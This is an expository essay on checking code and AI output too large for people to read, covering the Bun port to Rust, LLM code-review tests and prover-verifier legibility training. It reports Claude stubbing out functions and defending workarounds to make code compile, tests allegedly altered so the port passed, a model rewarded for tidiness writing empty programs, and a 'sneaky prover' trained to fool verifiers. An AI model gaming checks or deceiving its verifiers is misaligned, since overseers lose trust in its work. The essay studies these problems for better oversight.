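If nobody can review the whole program, it can be divided into parts small enough to understand and review separately. The standard objection is that this moves the difficulty into the connections between the parts. Ten parts have 45 possible pairs, and 100 parts have 4,950. Most pairs in a well-designed program don't affect each other, but somebody has to work out which ones do. The imaginary shop program had a delocalised defect even though each of its functions was reasonable on its own.

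The objection is strongest when the connections are invisible. A programmer can often make them explicit, so that a computer can check some of them. To prevent the shop program's mix-up between percentages and fractions, the programmer could give percentages a type of their own:

```python
class Percent:
    def __init__(self, value):
        self.value = value

def price_after(price, discount):
    return price * (100 - discount.value) / 100
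```

Now `price_after(80, Percent(25))` returns 60. If another function passes a plain 0.25, the program stops with an error instead of overcharging the customer, because an ordinary number has no `value`. A programmer could still write `Percent(0.25)` by mistake, so a reviewer has to check each place that creates a percentage, but no longer every place that uses one.

Splitting a program into parts therefore helps the reviewer when the parts have few connections and each part's requirements are simple to state. It helps much less when one part's correct behaviour depends on details of many others, because smaller parts are easier to review individually but leave more connections to check.

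### Reading the specification instead of the code

A specification states what a program must do. If a computer can check the program against it, people can review the specification instead of the code. This saves effort only when the specification is much simpler than the program. For example, a complete specification of the leap-year function consists of the three calendar rules, which are about as long as the function itself.

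Sorting is a better candidate. Some fast sorting programs are long and intricate, but a specification might say only that the output must be in ascending order. A short specification can still be wrong, though, and this one would accept the following program:

```python
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    return []
```

The specification for a program that sorts numbers has to require that the output be in order and that it contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification, because an empty list is in order. A reviewer who misses the omission could accept a useless program, even with a flawless proof that it meets the specification.

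Test suites and formal proofs both change what a reviewer has to check. With tests, someone has to check the inputs and expected answers, and whether important cases are missing. With a formal proof, a program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to read the proof itself. People still have to read the statement it proves, the definitions in that statement, and any assumptions about the rest of the system, and they have to trust the proof checker. If a proof shows that Hüffner's function agrees with a plain version, someone still has to check that the plain version follows the calendar.

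Zietsman (2026) makes a similar point about specifications in general. A program can follow a precise, consistent specification exactly and still fail to do what its users need. Automatic checking will then confirm that the code matches the specification but miss the failure.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Zietsman also had language models review code without a specification. The code was three sets of five Python functions with one planted bug in each, and each model reviewed every function five times.

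The bugs in the first set were textbook mistakes, including one in the century rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them every time. The bugs in the second set broke rules of a particular trade. One function used linear interpolation to estimate an interest rate between two known values, but the market convention is log-linear interpolation. Halfway between 4 and 9, the linear method gives 6.5 and the log-linear method gives 6. Claude missed this bug in all five reviews. Each time, it questioned whether the data were sorted but declared the code correct. It found a mistake about company shares in four of five reviews and the other three bugs every time.

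In the third set, four AI tools reviewed functions that broke published industry rules. The table shows how many of five reviews found each bug:

| What the function handles | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identity number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
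| Cost of electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The models missed the bug in 43 of 100 reviews. The aircraft function had swapped two figures, giving jets 45 minutes of reserve fuel and piston aircraft 30. Claude missed the swap in every review and wrote each time that the wrong figures were the official ones.

Rewriting these functions more clearly wouldn't have supplied the missing rule, but their descriptions could have stated it. In Zietsman's first attempt at the second set, the descriptions accidentally did this by spelling out the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove that information before running the test again.

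Executable scenarios, which are tests written as short examples of correct behaviour, caught all 15 bugs. But Zietsman wrote them to target known bugs, so this doesn't show how well ordinary specifications would do. Zietsman also chose the functions to make the argument, and newer models may know more of the rules. No people took part, and a hospital coding specialist would probably know the diagnosis rule, though most programmers would not.

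The results are best read as showing that clear code can break a rule without any sign of it. They don't show how common such bugs are. If a company's rule exists only in an internal document, a reviewer who hasn't seen the document is in the same position as the models were with the diagnosis codes.

### What people read in the Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the language Zig into Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he supervised the translation of 535,496 lines, excluding comments, in 11 days. The translation added just over a million lines, close to the size that Burns and colleagues had imagined. Most of these details come from Sumner's own account, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

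The aim was to remove accidental complexity. In Zig, programmers must release memory themselves, and many of Bun's bugs had come from forgetting to do so or doing it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. A planning document quoted in *TWiR quote of the week* identified 75 bugs that wouldn't compile in a language with Rust's protections. It also described about 14 bugs in Bun's C++ code as mostly of a kind that "survives any language".

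Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the project relied on several kinds of checking:

| What | How Sumner and Claude checked it |
|---|---|
| Guide to translating Zig into Rust, and a table of how long data stays in memory | Claude reviewed both, and Sumner read them |
| Agents' progress | Sumner read their outputs and looked for problems |
| Rust code | Two other copies of Claude reviewed every line, and Sumner read "a lot of" it beside the Zig |
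| Behaviour | Bun's existing tests, with about 1.4 million individual checks on Linux |

Sumner doesn't say what share of the code he read. Someone reading day and night for all 11 days, at 3 seconds a line, would have read about 317,000 lines, so the tests and the AI reviewers must have been the only check on most of the code.

The guide was about 600 lines long, according to Gergely Orosz in *The Pulse*, so Sumner could review the translation method much more thoroughly than its results. When he noticed a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting each case by hand. For example, when Claude was told to make the code compile, it replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and he reports that both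 problems stopped within hours.

The port also shows that splitting a program can reveal how its parts depend on each other. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 separate Rust packages. Rust doesn't allow packages to depend on each other in a circle, as parts of Bun did. Untangling these circles exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. The connections remained after the split, but the agents had to deal with them where the compiler could check the result.

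### Bugs that passed the port's checks

By July, Sumner knew of 19 new bugs introduced by the port, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Here is a simplified example, with the Zig line first:

```text
assert(insert(file) == index);
debug_assert!(insert(file) == index);
```

Both lines appear to add a file to a list and check its position. Zig runs `insert` in every build of the program. Rust leaves the entire second line out of release builds, the ones that users normally run, so the file never gets added. The AI reviewers accepted the line and the tests passed. The Rust was familiar to people who knew the Zig because it was translated so closely, but this also made the mistake easy to overlook.

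Another bug came from a combination of two mistakes. Claude had set the size of a block of memory to 64, which a comment beside it marked as a placeholder, while the Zig version used up to 2,048. The smaller size made Bun run out of room for file names in some large projects. It also exposed an old mistake that the port had copied from the Zig code, and Bun crashed.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch bugs in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, but the question is a good one. The best answer is that reviewers could also compare each piece of Rust with the Zig it replaced. This helps catch translation mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that were already in the Zig.

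The tests also needed review. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and he checked that they were running. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* cites critics who say that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both claims could be true, since a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted. Some changes may have been legitimate, but anyone relying on the suite would have to read them to find out.

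Rust narrows what people must read to rule out memory errors. Its compiler enforces memory safety except in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for it. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), itself written by an AI, counted 13,365 such blocks a week after the merge. In July they covered about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. That is still a lot to read, and reading only those blocks isn't always enough to rule out memory errors. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a short summary of a bug report, describes a function that could leave other code pointing at memory that was no longer valid. The function should have been marked `unsafe` but wasn't, so its callers had no warning.

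Bun's team also uses Miri, a tool that detects this kind of error while a program runs. In Miri's documentation, the Rust project warns that the tool checks only particular runs. If Miri finds an error, the code is definitely unsound, but if it finds none, there may still be an error in a case that nobody has tried.

Early use gave some evidence that the port achieved its purpose. Prisma, a company that runs other people's programs on Bun, tested both versions for a known memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version's stayed near 118 megabytes after 4,096. The comparison came from outside Anthropic, but it covered only one leak.

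The amount of code awaiting review kept growing after the merge. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's AI account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) reports that the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests from all contributors by the time the team released the Rust version in *Bun 1.4* on 20 August. Somebody has to accept or reject each one, though the totals don't measure the number of bugs, since a pull request may add a feature or duplicate another one.

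Liu (2026), a developer writing two days after the merge, predicted that the real trouble would come later, when an engineer had to investigate a strange bug in a system that nobody had ever fully understood. Liu imagined this happening after six months, which would be November 2026. Sumner's reply to this kind of concern is that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust, because the design is the same. That is reasonable for the code as first translated, but it will apply to less of Bun as agents rewrite the Rust and add to it.

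## Training models to write output that can be checked

Bun's team had to check code that Claude had already written. Developers can also try to train a model to write output that is easier to check. Output is legible if a weaker or hurried checker can judge it correctly. The main experiment on training for legibility used school mathematics. In comparable work on code, researchers have mostly rewarded tidiness rather than legibility.

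### Correct solutions that people struggled to judge

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. They first rewarded the model based only on its final answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

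Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most. As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model was not rewarded for confusing people.

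### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

To make the solutions easier to check, Kirchner's team used a prover-verifier game, adapting a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct, without seeing the right answer. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's initial training compute and stood in for a less able human checker. Each round of training has three steps:

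1. The verifier learns from a mixture of correct and wrong solutions to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover practises on a separate set of problems, with instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that it scores highly.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models and start again.

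Each round trains the verifier on tricks that fooled it in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

The exact reward depends on a solution's relative score, which is its verifier score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution at or below the average earns −1. Above the average, the helpful prover earns the relative score if the solution is correct and loses that amount if it is wrong. For the sneaky prover, the signs are reversed. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions an average score of 1:

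| Solution | Verifier score | Relative score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B, wrong | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C, correct | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Solution C is correct, but the helpful prover gets no more reward for it than for a wrong solution. The researchers also tried a rule that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier score solutions by style instead of learning to check the mathematics.

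Ideally, training would produce a helpful prover that always writes correct solutions the verifier accepts (completeness), and a verifier that rejects every wrong solution a similar prover could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game, in which provers can write anything, reaches a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold, but this guarantee doesn't extend to real models.

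The size of the verifier also mattered. Training with a verifier ten times smaller became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote rambling solutions, while a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

### Effects on human checkers

In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of solutions from different stages of training, again with 45 seconds for each. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the starting model, which was much less accurate at the mathematics. The prover's training used no human judgements, so the benefit carried over from the small verifier to people.

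People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. Separately, GPT-4 rated the soundness of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed low, which suggests that the mistakes became more isolated.

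OpenAI gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Shortened, the sneaky solutions read:

| Round | Shawna's age | Her father's age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 9 = 36 |
| 3 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 5 × 15 = 75 |

Anyone who checks the arithmetic will catch the first mistake. The arithmetic in the second solution is all correct, so the reader has to go back to the problem to see that Shawna's age should be 3 × 3.

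The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model given different instructions, so a developer who released it would be releasing a model trained to write convincing mistakes.

### The legibility tax

Training the prover to be checkable as well as correct made it less accurate than training it for correctness alone, a loss called the legibility tax. According to OpenAI's summary, the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training, a difference of about 20 percentage points.

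The reward rule may account for some of this, since it penalises correct solutions that score below average. Kirchner's team also suggests that having one model play both roles may have hurt the helpful prover, whose accuracy dipped at the end of each round. They suspect their estimate of the tax is also too pessimistic because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They propose training a second model to turn the first model's working into a clear explanation, much as a person can solve a problem on scrap paper and then write out a clean proof.

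### A translator for finished solutions

Kim and Lee trained a solver only to get the right answer and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to restate the solver's working in a form that a small verifier could check. A sneaky version of the translator was given the right answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
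| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable, because Kim and Lee re-created that game themselves with smaller models and some changes to the method. They stopped it after four rounds but ran the translator for eight. They also acknowledge that the ordinary prover had no room to work out the problem before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score.

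A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody tested whether the translations helped people. The figures show that the legibility tax disappeared, but not that the system's output remained legible.

Using a translator also creates a new risk, because the restatement may differ from the original. Kim and Lee report that 99.8% of translations were faithful, but they counted a translation as faithful if its final answer matched the solver's. They also gave the translator the solver's answer and instructed it to end with that answer, so the high figure is unsurprising and is little evidence that the reasoning matched.

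One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total for both days. The solver works out 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. The translator's first version included both steps. After eight rounds of training, its version left out the addition, calculating 126 and then giving the answer as 168. The sneaky translator's version also calculates 126, but gives that as the answer. A careful reader could fill in the missing addition, but a hurried one might well find the wrong version more convincing, because its answer matches its last calculation.

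Ideally, a translator would also make the mistakes in wrong solutions easy to see, but Kim and Lee's reward doesn't encourage this. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation loses points even if its verifier score is above average, and it loses more if the score is below average.

### Comparing a program with its restatement

In mathematics, a valid proof establishes the answer even if the solver reached it another way. With code, it matters which version people will run. Suppose a solver writes the first function below, and a translator shows the reviewer the second:

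```python
def original(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0

def restated(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The translator has corrected the bug without saying so. A reviewer who reads only the second function will rightly approve it, but if the team then releases the first, its users will get the wrong answer for 2000.

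As with Hüffner's leap-year formula, a computer can look for such differences by running both functions on the same inputs. Nobody has to work out the expected answers, but the choice of inputs still matters. Testing 1,000 random years would miss this difference about 8% of the time, while testing every year from 1 to 400 is certain to find it. Matching outputs would show only that the restatement is faithful, since both programs could share the same bug.

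The team could also release the restated version, so that the reviewer reads the code that will run. Comparing it with the original would still help catch mistakes the translator introduced. Such mistakes are common when current systems rewrite code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes two benchmarks of code rewriting. In one, at most 70% of agents' valid outputs preserved a program's functionality while improving qualities such as speed or maintainability. In the other, an agent completed only 39.4% of compound refactorings, which combine several changes.

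The game would be harder to set up for code. A school math problem has one correct answer to compare with the prover's, but a program can pass every available test and still be wrong, so the helpful prover could earn rewards for wrong programs that look convincing. Kirchner's team wanted to extend the method to code but tested it only on mathematics.

### Rewards for readable code

Researchers training models on code have mostly taken a simpler route and added a score for quality to the reward for passing tests. To interpret their results, it helps to separate three goals, shown here with the faulty leap-year function:

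| Goal | How to test it | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The code looks readable | Ask people which version they prefer | They choose the faulty function because it is short |
| People understand it | Ask what it returns for 2000 | They correctly answer False |
| People find its errors | Ask whether it is correct, without a hint | They approve it because they don't know the 400-year rule |

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, tested how the code looked to people. Their quality score comes from automatic checks for problems such as complex functions, missing documentation and security risks. Each problem adds a weight to a total W, from 0.5 for a trivial one to 10 for a critical one, and the score is

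quality = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

Quality makes up 50% of the reward, passing tests 30% and correct formatting 20%. The researchers trained three small models with and without the quality score:

| Model | Quality without → with | Tests passed without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 → 0.88 | 57% → 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 → 0.89 | 60% → 61% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 → 0.86 | 31% → 22% |

The paper concludes that quality improved without making the code less correct, but that isn't true of OLMo. The reward weights may be partly responsible. Under the published formula, a well-formatted program with no quality problems earns 0.70 even if it fails every test, which is more than the 0.67 earned by a fully correct program with two minor problems. This could push a model that struggles with the tasks toward writing tidy code rather than correct code. The differences could also be unreliable, because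 the dataset has only 200 problems.

Human judges preferred code from the Qwen model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. They didn't know which model had written which program, so this is good evidence that the code looked better to people. But they only had to choose the higher-quality snippet, not explain the code or find a bug in it.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, used a stricter quality score of 1 if an automatic checker found nothing wrong and 0 otherwise. For maintainability, the checker was MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent type labels in Python. These are the results for their largest model, with about seven billion parameters:

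| Training reward | Passes all tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and MyPy | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Rewarding both code quality and passing tests made this model's code no less correct than rewarding tests alone. Rewarding only quality was riskier. Trained that way, the smallest model's code passed the MyPy type checker on 99.8% of problems but passed the tests on 4.4%. In an early security experiment, a model rewarded only for quality learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments.

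The absence of a tax is less impressive than it looks, because type labels are easy to add. Changing the first line of the faulty leap-year function to `def is_leap(year: int) -> bool:` adds the labels MyPy requires but doesn't fix the bug. Type checks catch some errors, such as dividing text by a number. However, Yao and colleagues had no human readers, so their study can't show whether the code became easier to understand.

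Kadam also ran new experiments, which suggest that automatic scores can improve without people noticing a difference in the code. He trained two Gemma models in three ways and compared them with a simpler method that generates several programs and keeps the one that does best on automatic checks. The trained models' code had 2.5 to 6.7 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines. But two human raters scored the code from reinforcement learning only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error of about 0.26.

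All three trained versions of the larger Gemma model scored 8 to 11 points lower on correctness than the untrained model on HumanEval+, an older set of programming problems. There was no clear loss on contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Kadam suggests that the untrained model may have seen the older problems before, or that it had scored so near the maximum that it had little room to improve.

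A language model could also judge readability during training. *Themis (2026)* tests models for this role by checking whether they pick the preferred program from a pair, with readability and maintainability as one of five criteria. This only tests whether models can predict preferences, and they may not do even that well. Kadam cites a benchmark in which language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

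None of these studies of code measured how often reviewers approved wrong programs. Rewarding readability could raise that rate as well as lower it, because the reward also makes wrong programs tidier, and errors can be harder to notice in tidy code, as they were in the leap-year function with convincing names. The prover-verifier game at least penalises the helpful prover for convincing mistakes and trains the verifier to recognise them.
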